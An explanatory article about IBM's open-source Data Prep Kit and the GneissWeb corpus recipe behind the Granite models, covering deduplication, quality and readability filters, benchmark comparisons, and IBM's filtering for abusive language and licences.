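# IBM's GneissWeb and Data Prep Kit: the open data recipe and tools behind the Granite models

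## What did IBM release, and how does Data Prep Kit work?

Granite is IBM's family of language models. Anyone may download the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and use them commercially under the Apache 2.0 licence. The latest generation, Granite 4.2, came out in August 2026 in versions with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters (iMagazine, *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2*, 2026). IBM's *granite-4.2-30b* page lists the same licence for the largest version.

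IBM has also published part of its work on preparing training data. Data Prep Kit, which launched in May 2024 according to IBM's *Open sourcing data prep tools for large language models*, is an open-source toolkit for cleaning, labelling and filtering text and code. In February 2025, IBM released GneissWeb, a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), along with the recipe for selecting it from FineWeb, a larger public corpus. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues report in *GneissWeb* (2025) that they prepared the whole corpus with Data Prep Kit.

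### Where the text comes from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus. Emami Gohari and colleagues put the Granite 3.0 corpus at 12 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 3 corpus at 15 trillion.

Only the web supplies this much text, and most open corpora start from Common Crawl. This non-profit has crawled the web since 2007 and publishes a new snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot held 2.7 billion pages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, describes in its *FineWeb* report how it turned 96 of these snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of English.

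Its engineers first extracted the text from the raw HTML instead of using Common Crawl's ready-made text version. On one 2019 snapshot, the ready-made version had 254 billion tokens and their own extraction had 200 billion, but models trained on the ready-made version performed worse. Much of the extra text was menus and other boilerplate. The engineers then removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, and applied rules to filter out low-quality and repetitive text. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

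Hugging Face first tried deduplication, the removal of repeated text, across all the snapshots together, working back from the newest. Models trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens were hardly better than models trained on the data with its duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine tenths removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot on its own left 20 trillion tokens and produced much better models. However, a page that Common Crawl visited in several months can still appear in FineWeb several times.

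Hugging Face borrowed most of the remaining filters, which are simple rules of thumb, from C4, an older web corpus, and added three. These three remove a document if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if 10% or more of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

### Tables, transforms and runtimes

Data Prep Kit is IBM's counterpart to datatrove, the library Hugging Face wrote for data preparation. Wood, Lublinsky and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data-Prep-Kit* that after a data scientist gets a cleaning step working on a small sample, someone has to re-engineer it for a cluster, which takes skills that many data scientists lack. IBM built the toolkit to let the same step run in both places.

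Data Prep Kit stores documents in Parquet files, a common format for large tables, with one document per row. One column holds the text, and others hold an identifier or results from earlier steps. A processing module, or *transform*, takes a table and returns zero or more tables. Many transforms only add a column. Language identification, for instance, adds a language and a confidence score but removes nothing. A separate transform then drops rows that fail a condition the user has written in the style of a database query. The user can therefore set a stricter threshold without rerunning language identification.

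Wood and colleagues show that a new transform requires little code, using a sample that adds a greeting to every row. Its core is a function of a few lines that takes a table and returns it with a column of greetings. The library handles file access and distributes work across machines, so the function needs no code for either. A launcher reads the settings, and an orchestrator lists the input files and starts the workers. Each worker reads a file, passes its contents to the transform, writes the result and takes the next file. The library can also compare the input and output folders and skip files that already have results, so a job that crashes can resume where it stopped.

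The workers run in one of three environments, which IBM calls runtimes. In *Architecture of Data Prep Kit Framework*, Lublinsky recommends plain Python when the data fits on one computer and the job takes minutes or tens of minutes. Ray, an open-source framework for spreading Python programs over many machines, runs on anything from a laptop to a cluster of thousands. Spark, another cluster framework, covers the same range, but Data Prep Kit passes it only the list of file names, and the workers read the data themselves. As of March 2025, Lublinsky considered the Spark support less mature than the other two. Spark also supports fewer modules. The Data Prep Kit documentation site lists 25, only five of which run in all three environments.

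Users of the library still have to consider the runtime for some tasks. Exact deduplication, for example, needs memory shared by all workers, and Lublinsky notes that it fails when Python splits the work among several processes on one machine.

For routine production, IBM adds Kubeflow Pipelines, which runs sequences of jobs on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing clusters. Each transform becomes a small pipeline that works out its settings, starts a Ray cluster, runs the job and shuts the cluster down, even if the job fails. A "super pipeline" chains several of these pipelines, and an operator can start it from a web page without writing code.

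### One document, from web page to tokens

Users choose their own modules and order, but a pipeline for web text might process a museum's page of opening hours as follows. The ingestion transform strips the HTML with trafilatura, the extraction library that Hugging Face also used, and writes the text as a row. Another transform gives the row a unique number. The two deduplication transforms check the corpus for exact or near copies of the page. Language identification labels it English. A quality transform adds several statistics about the text, the privacy transform redacts personal information, and another module scores abusive language. The filter then keeps or drops the row based on the accumulated columns. If the row is kept, the tokenizer converts its text into the sequence of tokens used to train a model.

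Deduplication is the most intricate part of this. Exact deduplication uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. *Granite Code Models* (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM, when preparing the data for a set of programming models, computed a SHA-256 hash for each document and removed records with identical hashes. The SHA-256 hash of "hello world" always begins b94d27b9, while that of "Hello World" begins a591a6d4, with no visible relation to the first. So if another site has copied the museum's page letter for letter, the hashes match and one row is removed, but if the copy has even one extra space, the hashes differ and both rows stay.

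Data Prep Kit's *Exact Deduplication Transform* stores the hashes it has already encountered in a shared cache and can save that cache to disk, so a later run only has to process new files. Unlike most of the toolkit, it removes duplicates instead of labeling them.

Near-copies need a measure of likeness. Suppose three pages contain these sentences:

- A: the museum opens at nine every day except Monday
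- B: the museum opens at nine every day except Tuesday
- C: the museum opens at ten every day except Monday

Each sentence splits into eight overlapping pairs of words, called shingles, such as "the museum", "museum opens" and "opens at". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together. A and B share seven out of nine, which gives 0.78. A and C share six out of ten, or 0.60, because C's changed word is in the middle and alters two shingles, while B's is at the end and alters only one. Mishra and colleagues set their threshold at 0.7, so C stays, but A and B count as duplicates and one of them is removed, even though their closing days differ. In a document of ordinary length, changing a single word would hardly change the score.

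Computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair in a large corpus is impractical, since a billion documents make about 500 quadrillion pairs. MinHash estimates it without comparing the texts directly. It applies a hash function to every shingle of a document and keeps only the smallest value. A and B have nine different shingles between them, each equally likely to have the smallest hash. The two documents keep the same value only if that shingle is one of the seven they share, so the chance of a match is seven in nine, which is exactly their Jaccard similarity. *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark for software verification, states the same property for code files in an appendix. MinHash repeats the process with many hash functions and uses the share of matches as its estimate of the similarity.

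The software must still choose which documents to compare. It sorts the minimum values into bands and compares only documents that match on every value in at least one band. For FineWeb, Hugging Face used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8, so two documents with similarity *s* match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That probability is about 87% for A and B, whose similarity is 0.78, and still 21% for documents with a similarity of 0.60.

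FineWeb treats documents that match in any band as duplicates, while Data Prep Kit's *Fuzzy Dedup* transform adds a second check. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of the matched documents, using all their minimum values, and separates those below the threshold. This would separate most pairs like A and C that passed the band test. The transform then keeps the largest document from each remaining cluster, and the user can label the others instead of deleting them.

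### How fast it runs

IBM Research's *Reinventing data preparation on cloud to scale enterprise AI* distinguishes steps that process each document separately, such as language identification, from deduplication, which has to compare each document with the rest. This difference explains most of the timings, because adding processors proportionally reduces the time taken by steps that process documents separately.

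Wood and colleagues tested scaling on 40 machines, each with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory, using Common Crawl snapshots. When they doubled the number of cores, the time per terabyte fell by about 40% on average, compared with 50% for perfect scaling. The gains flattened at the highest core counts, which they attributed to the dataset being too small for that many cores. Transforms that run a model, such as language identification, were slower than ones that only attach a number.

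They also timed the two kinds of deduplication. The last column multiplies their minutes by their cores:

| Method | Data | Share removed | Minutes | Cores | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 332 GB | 3.3% | 5.2 | 320 | 28 |
| Fuzzy | 332 GB | 4.9% | 107.5 | 320 | 573 |
| Exact | 2 TB | 16.1% | 38.2 | 480 | 305 |
| Fuzzy | 2 TB | 24.3% | 1,511.7 | 480 | 12,093 |

In these results, six times as much data took eleven times as many core-hours for exact deduplication and twenty-one times as many for fuzzy deduplication. That doesn't really support Wood and colleagues' view that performance is consistent whatever the size of the data. The larger dataset also had about five times the proportion of duplicates, so size may not be the whole cause. The fuzzy step, which used 480 cores for 25 hours on two terabytes, will probably take most of the computing time in a run.

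IBM's own production runs are far larger, using up to 100,000 virtual processors to turn 14 petabytes of raw data into 40 trillion tokens, according to IBM Research. Part of the speed came from IBM's cloud, where a fast file system held the data between steps so that processors did not have to wait for storage. IBM Research says the team turned "much of" this work into Data Prep Kit, but the toolkit does not include IBM's cloud infrastructure.

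### Which modules IBM used for Granite

Goyal and Daijavad write in *Introducing Data Prep Kit (DPK)* that the modules produced pretraining datasets for the open Granite models. The documentation site more cautiously describes the modules as "tested" in producing such datasets. IBM Research states that every Granite code and language model IBM had open-sourced over the preceding year was trained on data that went through the team's process, but this statement is about the internal pipeline.

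It is harder to tell which specific modules IBM used. Wood and colleagues cite the Granite Code paper for exact deduplication, fuzzy deduplication and the tokenizer, and a second Granite paper for the module that orders the files in a code repository. In the Granite Code paper, Mishra and colleagues describe further steps with close counterparts in the toolkit: they sorted files by programming language, applied quality rules, filtered by licence and for abusive language, redacted personal information, and scanned for malware with ClamAV, which the toolkit's malware module also uses. This is good evidence that IBM used these modules for the 2024 code models. For later Granite models, there are only general statements, with no details of which modules ran or with what settings.

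GneissWeb is better documented in this respect, and its steps are also part of the toolkit. Version 1.0.1 added GneissWeb transforms, according to the release notes on the *Data Preparation Toolkit Transforms using Ray* page on PyPI, where Python users download the package.

### Who looks after it now

IBM contributed Data Prep Kit and two other projects to the LF AI & Data Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation, which accepted them on 29 April 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *AI Workflows Get New Open Source Tools to Advance Document Intelligence* (2025). In *IBM contributes key open-source projects to Linux Foundation*, Brad Topol of IBM told Nicoud that the company wanted to make it easy "for others—not just us—to contribute". Topol also chairs the foundation's governing board, so the project remained closely tied to IBM.

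Outside interest has grown slowly since. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 861 stars (users' bookmarks) and 224 open issues on the project's GitHub page in December 2025. By early November 2026 the figures were 968 and 194, according to Enterprise DNA's *IBM data-prep-kit* entry, an automatic listing that draws on GitHub. The entry lists version 1.1.8, released on 22 June 2026, as the latest, and the code had last changed 37 days before the listing was checked. People who reported a problem waited a median of 72.6 days for a first reply. The project is still active, but a team that builds on it may have to fix bugs itself.

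## How does GneissWeb choose its text, and does the choice make better models?

IBM wanted to keep about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, which is a lot for filtered web text. Hugging Face filtered FineWeb more strictly to make FineWeb-Edu. It scored each document for educational value with a single classifier and kept 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the total. Strict filtering works well at small scale. According to *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), models trained on 38 billion tokens filtered this way performed about as well as models trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens.

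Pretraining usually goes through its corpus only once or a few times, but a run of 12 trillion tokens, the size of Granite 3.0's, would need nine passes over FineWeb-Edu. It would need little more than one over GneissWeb. Emami Gohari and colleagues designed GneissWeb for the long first stage of pretraining, where a model needs breadth, and left the smaller, cleaner datasets for a short second stage. They looked for the combination of filters that gave the best benchmark scores while keeping roughly 10 trillion tokens, and the resulting dataset has 9.8 trillion.

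### Cutting repeated passages

FineWeb's deduplication compares whole documents, so it misses passages, such as long legal notices, that recur in otherwise different pages. IBM's first step finds these passages with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages end up side by side in the list, so the program only has to compare neighbours. It keeps the first copy of any repeated passage of about 50 tokens or more and cuts the later copies, leaving the rest of each document in place.

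To make this feasible, IBM split each Common Crawl snapshot into parts (shards) of roughly equal size and ran the program on each shard separately. The drawback is that a notice with copies in two shards remains in both.

### Scoring each document

The next steps attach scores to the documents. Two scores come from fastText, a classifier that needs much less compute than a language model. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how likely a document is to be of high quality.

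IBM took the first classifier from DCLM, another open data project. Its examples of good text were instructions with answers and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. IBM trained the second classifier itself, on 200,000 good and 200,000 bad documents. Mixtral, an open language model, rated 600,000 FineWeb documents for IBM from 1 to 5 for educational quality. IBM drew the bad documents from those rated 1 or 2, and 10,000 of the good ones from those rated 4 or 5. The other 190,000 good documents were synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a smaller Mixtral model.

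The two classifiers can disagree completely. Emami Gohari and colleagues show a plain web page on the warning signs of Alzheimer's disease, which DCLM's classifier scored at 0.000021 and IBM's at 0.857. A filter using only DCLM's classifier would drop this useful page. IBM wrote in an early description of the dataset that DCLM's classifier favours well-formatted documents, such as those with bullet points, and misses informative pages without much formatting. That doesn't explain this case very well, since most of the Alzheimer's page is a list of eleven signs.

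The third score measures readability. IBM tried several formulas and got the best results with McAlpine-EFLAW, which estimates how hard a text is for someone who learned English as a foreign language:

readability = (*W* + *M*) / *S*

*W* is the number of words, *M* the number of "mini-words" of up to three letters, and *S* the number of sentences. A higher score means text that is harder to read. "The museum opens at nine every day except Monday" has nine words and three mini-words, so it scores 12. A page of synonyms for "city", with hundreds of words between one full stop and the next, scored 510, and a page listing possible license plates scored 199.5.

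The last score is the number of tokens divided by the number of characters. In ordinary English a token covers about four characters, so the ratio is near 0.25. IBM added the score after staff looked through low-quality documents that the other scores had missed and noticed that documents of similar length produced very different numbers of tokens. The filter removes documents with very high or very low ratios.

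IBM's examples of what this filter catches are less convincing than the synonym lists. One of the paper's five example documents is mostly link addresses, and the other four mix English with Chinese, Greek, Inuktitut, or Persian and Punjabi. One of those four has passages of Plutarch with translations, and another has a Persian poem with a careful commentary. A tokenizer built mainly for English and code breaks other scripts into many small pieces, so a high ratio may just mean that a page is bilingual. The ratio also depends on the tokenizer, and IBM tested only StarCoder's.

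### Looser limits for four subjects

Good writing about science is often hard to read, so a single readability limit would remove too much of it. IBM therefore trained four more fastText classifiers to recognise science, education, technology and medicine, and applied looser limits on readability and tokens per character to text on those subjects. It also tried loosening the limits for news and politics, business, and personal finance, but the resulting models were worse.

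The published pseudocode doesn't quite match this description. It assigns every document to whichever of the four subjects scores highest, and has limits only for those four. Followed literally, it provides no stricter limits for documents on other subjects, such as recipes or football reports.

### The rule, worked on one page

Daijavad (2025), in *Introducing GneissWeb*, writes the final rule as (A AND B) OR (A AND C). A means that at least one of the two quality classifiers scores the document above its threshold, B that the document is readable enough, and C that its tokens per character are within the normal range. This simplifies to:

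A AND (B OR C)

The paper uses symbols for the thresholds, so this example uses invented values: 0.1 for both classifiers, a readability score below 60, and between 0.15 and 0.40 tokens per character. Suppose a museum's page has 120 words, 30 of them mini-words, in six sentences, with 720 characters and 180 tokens.

- DCLM's classifier scores it at 0.02 and IBM's at 0.30. One of them is above 0.1, so A holds.
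- Readability is (120 + 30) / 6 = 25, so B holds.
- Tokens per character are 180 / 720 = 0.25, so C holds, and the page stays.

Suppose the museum sets out the same text as a table without full stops. The formula counts one sentence, the readability score rises to 150, and B fails. C still holds, so GneissWeb keeps the page. If both classifiers had scored the page below 0.1, GneissWeb would have removed it, however readable it was.

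A document that no classifier rates highly is therefore removed, while the other two tests remove a document only if it fails both. The synonym list that scored 510 could stay in GneissWeb if a classifier rated it highly and its token ratio was normal. The actual threshold for IBM's classifier also seems to be low, because one of the paper's examples of a page it selects, about financial advisers writing books, scored only 0.13. The rule does not cover abusive language or licences.

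In a sample of more than two billion documents, the rule kept about 51%. GneissWeb as a whole keeps about 65% of FineWeb's tokens, so the documents it keeps are probably longer than the ones it drops.

### Results against FineWeb

To compare corpora, IBM trained ablation models, which differ only in their training data. They all used Meta's Llama architecture. For the main comparison, Emami Gohari and colleagues drew three random subsets of 350 billion tokens from each corpus and trained one model on each subset, so every score is an average of three runs.

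IBM tested the models on 11 benchmarks, including school science exams (ARC), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag). It picked these because small models score above chance on them, improve during training and get similar results from run to run. All 11 are also in a wider set of 20 benchmarks. The table gives average scores on the 11 benchmarks in percent, with standard deviations, and gains in percentage points. FineWeb-Edu-Score-2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens, is a less strictly filtered version of FineWeb-Edu.

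| Model size | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu-Score-2 | GneissWeb | Gain over FineWeb, 11 benchmarks | Gain over FineWeb, 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 56.26 ± 0.14 | 57.36 ± 0.19 | 58.40 ± 0.19 | 2.14 | 1.49 |
| 3 billion | 60.31 ± 0.21 | 61.63 ± 0.04 | 62.83 ± 0.24 | 2.52 | 1.95 |
| 7 billion | 64.61 ± 0.23 | 65.51 ± 0.34 | 67.34 ± 0.26 | 2.73 | 1.75 |

The gains on the 11 benchmarks are many times the standard deviations, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They also grow with longer training. After 100 billion tokens, IBM measured gains of 1.83 points for models with 3 billion parameters and 2.04 points for those with 7 billion.

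The improvement is uneven, though. At 1.4 billion parameters, models trained on GneissWeb scored 2.5 points higher than those trained on FineWeb in reading comprehension, but only 0.3 points higher in common-sense reasoning. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu-Score-2 did better than those trained on GneissWeb in world knowledge.

The evidence for GneissWeb comes almost entirely from the 11 benchmarks that IBM also used to design the recipe. The wider set of benchmarks includes those 11 and adds nine others. The gain on those nine, calculated from the two averages, is about 0.4 points at 1.4 billion parameters, 1.0 at 3 billion and less than 0.2 at 7 billion, if each version of a benchmark counts equally. Part of the reason is that these benchmarks are too hard or too noisy for small models. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, IBM found that the models were still guessing at the end of training.

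IBM's documents are inconsistent about which model size gained 2.73 points. In the preprint's introduction, Emami Gohari and colleagues attribute the gain to the 1.4-billion-parameter models, but their results show 2.14 points for that size and 2.73 for the 7-billion-parameter models. IBM used 2.14 as the headline figure in an earlier description of the dataset. In the abstract of the version later published at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, the researchers repeat 2.73 without naming a model size. In an online summary of the full conference paper, the gain is for the 7-billion-parameter model, which matches the preprint's results.

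### Which steps produced the gain

IBM also tested individual steps, mostly by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 35 billion tokens. One such run took under five hours on 64 of Nvidia's H100 processors. To save computing time, IBM scored these models on eight of the 11 benchmarks. The model trained on FineWeb alone scored 51.94. The readability filter on its own raised the score to 53.20, and the tokens-per-character filter on its own raised it to 52.85 (52.78 elsewhere in the preprint). The preprint gives no standard deviations for these figures.

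Deduplication needed a longer test because its benefit hardly appears in short runs. After 350 billion tokens, a model trained on deduplicated FineWeb scored 57.39, against 55.99 for one trained on ordinary FineWeb, and most of the difference emerged after 260 billion. The gain was 1.40 points, compared with 2.14 for the whole recipe at the same model size. This comparison is rough, since it rests on one run per dataset and probably fewer benchmarks, but it suggests that removing repeated passages, the least novel part of the recipe, may account for more than half of the improvement. That would also help explain why GneissWeb's lead grows with longer training.

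IBM then compared five rules for combining the scores. For each rule, it adjusted the classifier thresholds to keep at least 10 trillion tokens, so that no rule could do better just by discarding more text.

| A document stays if it passes | Average score |
|---|---|
| No filter (FineWeb) | 50.74 ± 0.39 |
| Either classifier, readability and token ratio | 51.18 ± 0.53 |
| Any two of: either classifier, readability, token ratio | 51.19 ± 0.17 |
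| Either classifier, or both readability and token ratio | 51.06 ± 0.11 |
| Both classifiers, and readability or token ratio | 51.29 ± 0.05 |
| Either classifier, and readability or token ratio (GneissWeb) | 51.66 ± 0.19 |

GneissWeb's rule scored highest, but its lead over the rule that requires every test is 0.48 points, less than the 0.53 standard deviation of that rule's scores. IBM repeated this comparison with 7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, and GneissWeb's rule scored higher again, 63.09 to 62.65. The summary of the conference paper by Emami Gohari and colleagues gives a wider gap for the small models, 54.29 to 53.53, but no standard deviations. So the filters seem to help, but the evidence for this exact combination is weaker. Emami Gohari and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to tune every threshold or try more rules, and that there is probably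 room for improvement.

### Is it the best open corpus?

IBM claims that GneissWeb outperforms the best open datasets with more than 5 trillion tokens. The size limit matters a great deal, as the scores for 1.4-billion-parameter models show:

| Corpus | Trillion tokens | 11 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 61.36 | 51.09 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 58.44 | 48.91 |
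| GneissWeb | 9.8 | 58.40 | 48.82 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.6 | 57.77 | 48.11 |
| FineWeb-Edu-Score-2 | 5.4 | 57.36 | 48.16 |
| FineWeb | 15 | 56.26 | 47.33 |
| Dolma | 3 | 54.18 | 47.39 |

Models trained on DCLM-Baseline score almost 3 points higher on the 11 benchmarks than models trained on GneissWeb. That gap is larger than GneissWeb's lead over FineWeb. The DCLM project selected DCLM-Baseline with the same classifier that IBM borrowed for GneissWeb. FineWeb-Edu is about an eighth the size of GneissWeb, and models trained on the two datasets score level.

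IBM argues that corpora such as DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu are too small for the first stage of pretraining. This is plausible, but IBM's experiments don't test it. A run of 350 billion tokens uses about 4% of GneissWeb, 9% of DCLM-Baseline and 27% of FineWeb-Edu, so none of the models ran out of fresh text. A direct test would train models on 10 trillion tokens and compare one pass over GneissWeb with two or three over DCLM-Baseline. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) study this general problem in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, because they expect the limited size of heavily filtered datasets to become a practical constraint as computing budgets grow. IBM's runs only show which text is better when there is plenty of it, and DCLM-Baseline does better under that condition.

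IBM compared GneissWeb with only two other corpora above 5 trillion tokens, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu-Score-2, and GneissWeb is itself derived from FineWeb. Emami Gohari and colleagues mention Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, as concurrent work but don't include it in their results. About 30% of Nemotron-CC is synthetic text, made by rephrasing web pages. Nvidia has since released versions 2.0 and 2.1. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose English web training data was built from all three versions. One team's choice doesn't prove that Nemotron-CC is better than GneissWeb, but a direct test of the two is the most important comparison missing from IBM's results.

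IBM tested the GneissWeb recipe only on English text. It expects the corpus to contain little code or mathematics, because FineWeb's filters select for ordinary prose. It suggests adding other sources for both.

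## What do IBM's filters for abusive language and licensing cover?

GneissWeb's filters select for quality. IBM's researchers also filtered Granite's training data for hate speech, profanity, bias and pirated material, and "avoided copyrighted content", according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. In *IBM Granite 4.0*, Soule and Bergmann describe the data as "ethically acquired" and cleared for enterprise use.

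These claims are about Granite and don't automatically extend to the recipe and tools IBM has released. Data Prep Kit includes some of the relevant filters, but users have to switch them on and choose the settings. The GneissWeb recipe covers neither abusive language nor licences, so a company that uses it to train its own model gets less filtering than IBM describes for Granite unless it adds those filters itself.

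### The eight steps

IBM described its internal pipeline in its answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university-led project that scores AI developers on 100 disclosure indicators. The table compares the eight pipeline steps in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* with the open releases. "2024 list" means the modules Wood and colleagues listed in their toolkit paper.

| Granite's internal pipeline | Module in Data Prep Kit | GneissWeb recipe |
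|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove code repositories without a permissive licence | Yes, but the user supplies the list of licences | No |
| 2. Remove pages from sites on a blocklist | None in the 2024 list | Only FineWeb's blocklist of adult sites |
| 3. Extract text from HTML and PDF files | Yes | Already done in FineWeb |
| 4. Keep text in 12 languages | Yes | English only |
| 5. Remove exact and near copies of documents | Yes | Cuts repeated passages |
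| 6. Filter abusive language and malware | Yes | No |
| 7. Filter out low-quality documents | Yes | Yes, with different filters |
| 8. Score and filter instruction data | None in the 2024 list | No |

IBM's answers are inconsistent about which steps use Data Prep Kit. IBM first says that every step except text extraction does, then describes in-house tools for the licence check and the blocklist, and finally says that steps 5 to 8 use the toolkit. Soule and Bergmann write that IBM prepared all of Granite 4.0's training datasets with it. All these accounts include step 6, the abuse filter, so IBM probably runs that step in Data Prep Kit. The licence check and the blocklist, which matter most for copyright, may exist only inside the company.

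### How the classifiers score a sentence

IBM calls abusive language HAP, short for hate, abuse and profanity. Jonker and Gomstyn's *Purifying AI* defines hate speech as hatred toward people because of attributes such as race, religion or disability. Abusive language is meant to bully or demean, and profanity includes expletives, insults and sexually explicit words. A single classifier covers all three and returns one score, so a user can't remove hate speech while keeping ordinary swearing.

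The classifier scores each sentence from 0 to 1. In *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee, 2024), "Those people are very nice indeed" scores 0.0003. Changing "nice" to "bad" raises the score to 0.3588, and changing it to "shamelessly bad" raises it to 0.6120. Replacing "shamelessly" with an obscenity raises it to 0.9836.

At the researchers' illustrative cut-off of 0.5, "shamelessly bad" counts as HAP. They found that the fragment "shame" contributed most to the result. The sentence is unkind, but it has no swear word and doesn't identify "those people", so single words seem to affect the score a lot.

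The training data may be part of the reason. For English, IBM used human-labelled datasets, including a large set of online comments. For other languages it also used lists of toxic words, labelling a sentence as HAP if it contained a listed word and as acceptable if it didn't. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat a slur in a court report the same way as a slur in a threat. Tillmann and colleagues partly corrected for this by having people check high-scoring sentences and remove false positives. For languages with no labelled data, such as Japanese, they machine-translated English examples and kept the English labels.

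Their detectors covered 11 languages. Granite's pipeline keeps 12, but the detectors didn't cover two of them, Czech and Korean. IBM may have added them since 2024, but in its answers to the index it didn't say which languages the HAP filter covers. The small classifier IBM has released, which is Data Prep Kit's default, is for English only.

IBM filters code more simply. For the 2024 code models, Mishra and colleagues counted how often words from a HAP dictionary appeared in each file, including its comments, and removed files whose count exceeded a threshold. This method can't distinguish an insult in a comment from the word list inside a profanity filter.

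### From sentences to documents

IBM describes two ways to judge whole documents when filtering pretraining data. According to *Hate, Abuse, and Profanity (HAP) Annotation*, Data Prep Kit gives each document the score of its highest-scoring sentence. Tillmann and colleagues instead suggest discarding a document if a certain percentage of its sentences score above a threshold. IBM Research's *Granite Foundation Models* (2024), a report on an earlier 13-billion-parameter model, also describes calculating the percentage of HAP sentences.

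The choice makes a big difference for long documents. Suppose a news article has 200 sentences and one of them quotes an insult that scores 0.98. Data Prep Kit gives the whole article 0.98, the same as a page of nothing but insults. Under the percentage method, only 0.5% of the article is HAP, so the filter would almost certainly keep the article.

Classifier errors also add up. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless document of *n* sentences contains at least one flagged sentence is

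1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 10% for 10 sentences and 63% for 100. A user who filters on the highest score will therefore lose many long, harmless documents unless the cut-off is very high. The transform outputs only the highest score, so switching to the percentage method means changing the code and scoring the text again.

Scoring text takes a lot of computation, so IBM built a small classifier. It has 38 million parameters and processed 6,160 tokens per second in IBM's processor test, compared with 1,140 for the version with 125 million. At that speed, the small classifier would take about 51 years to score a corpus of 10 trillion tokens on the test machine, or 45 hours on 10,000 such machines. The larger version would take more than five times as long.

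IBM says less about accuracy. In the smaller classifier's model card, IBM Research (2024) shows comparisons as charts and states that the classifier outperforms most popular models. In the *granite guardian hap 125m* card, IBM claims that the larger classifier has the best average on eight toxicity benchmarks. Users can't tell from either claim how many harmless web pages a given cut-off would remove. IBM also warns of false positives and negatives on text unlike the training data, and notes that earlier research found biases in toxicity detection.

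IBM doesn't disclose the HAP cut-off it used for Granite. In the 13-billion-parameter report, IBM Research says staff set thresholds after studying the distribution of scores, but gives no numbers. Mishra and colleagues do the same for code. IBM does publish exact limits for quality, such as removing documents in which more than 90% of lines are bullet points. Without the HAP cut-off, outsiders can't tell whether the filter removes 0.1% of the web or 10%.

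### What removing toxic text does to a model

IBM filters abusive text because a model that learns from such text may produce it. The GneissWeb experiments don't test this, but other researchers have studied it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained several versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More toxic training data made the models' output more toxic, as IBM would expect. But it also gave the models a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the behaviour easier to suppress. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity as they generated text, the models trained on toxic text offered a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability.

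This result covers only small models and a few ways of suppressing toxicity, so it doesn't justify leaving abuse in Granite's data. It does suggest that training on the cleanest corpus may not produce the least toxic model, and that IBM would have to test its filter together with its later safety training to know whether the filter helps.

A second problem is that filters can remove some groups' text more often than others'. The older web corpus C4 removed every page containing any word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including many that weren't offensive.

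IBM's classifier considers the whole sentence, so it should do better than a word list. But some of its training labels came from word lists, and IBM scores each document by its highest-scoring sentence, which is close to C4's rule of removing any page that contains a bad word. IBM could check whether the classifier does better by publishing removal rates for different dialects and groups.

### Licences, blocked sites and data clearance

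IBM's licence check applies to code. Repositories usually have a licence file, and a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache allows reuse with few conditions. IBM compares each repository's licence with a predefined list and removes repositories that don't qualify. IBM did not include the list in its answers to the index.

According to the Data Prep Kit documentation, the open counterpart reads a column of licence names and marks each row as approved or not. If a row has several licences, all of them must be on the approved list. The example settings list only MIT and Apache and reject code without a licence. The module doesn't read the code itself, so a wrong label gives a wrong result. Another module removes licence and copyright notices from code files, so anyone who uses it needs to record the licences separately.

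Web pages rarely come with a licence that software can check, so IBM uses a blocklist of sites known for pirated or harmful content. According to IBM Research's report on the 13-billion-parameter model, the blocklist includes sites from the US government's 2022 review of notorious piracy markets. That review is public, but IBM did not publish its full blocklist with the report or with its answers to the index. More recently, IBM started using a list of state-backed disinformation sites from NewsGuard, which rates news sources.

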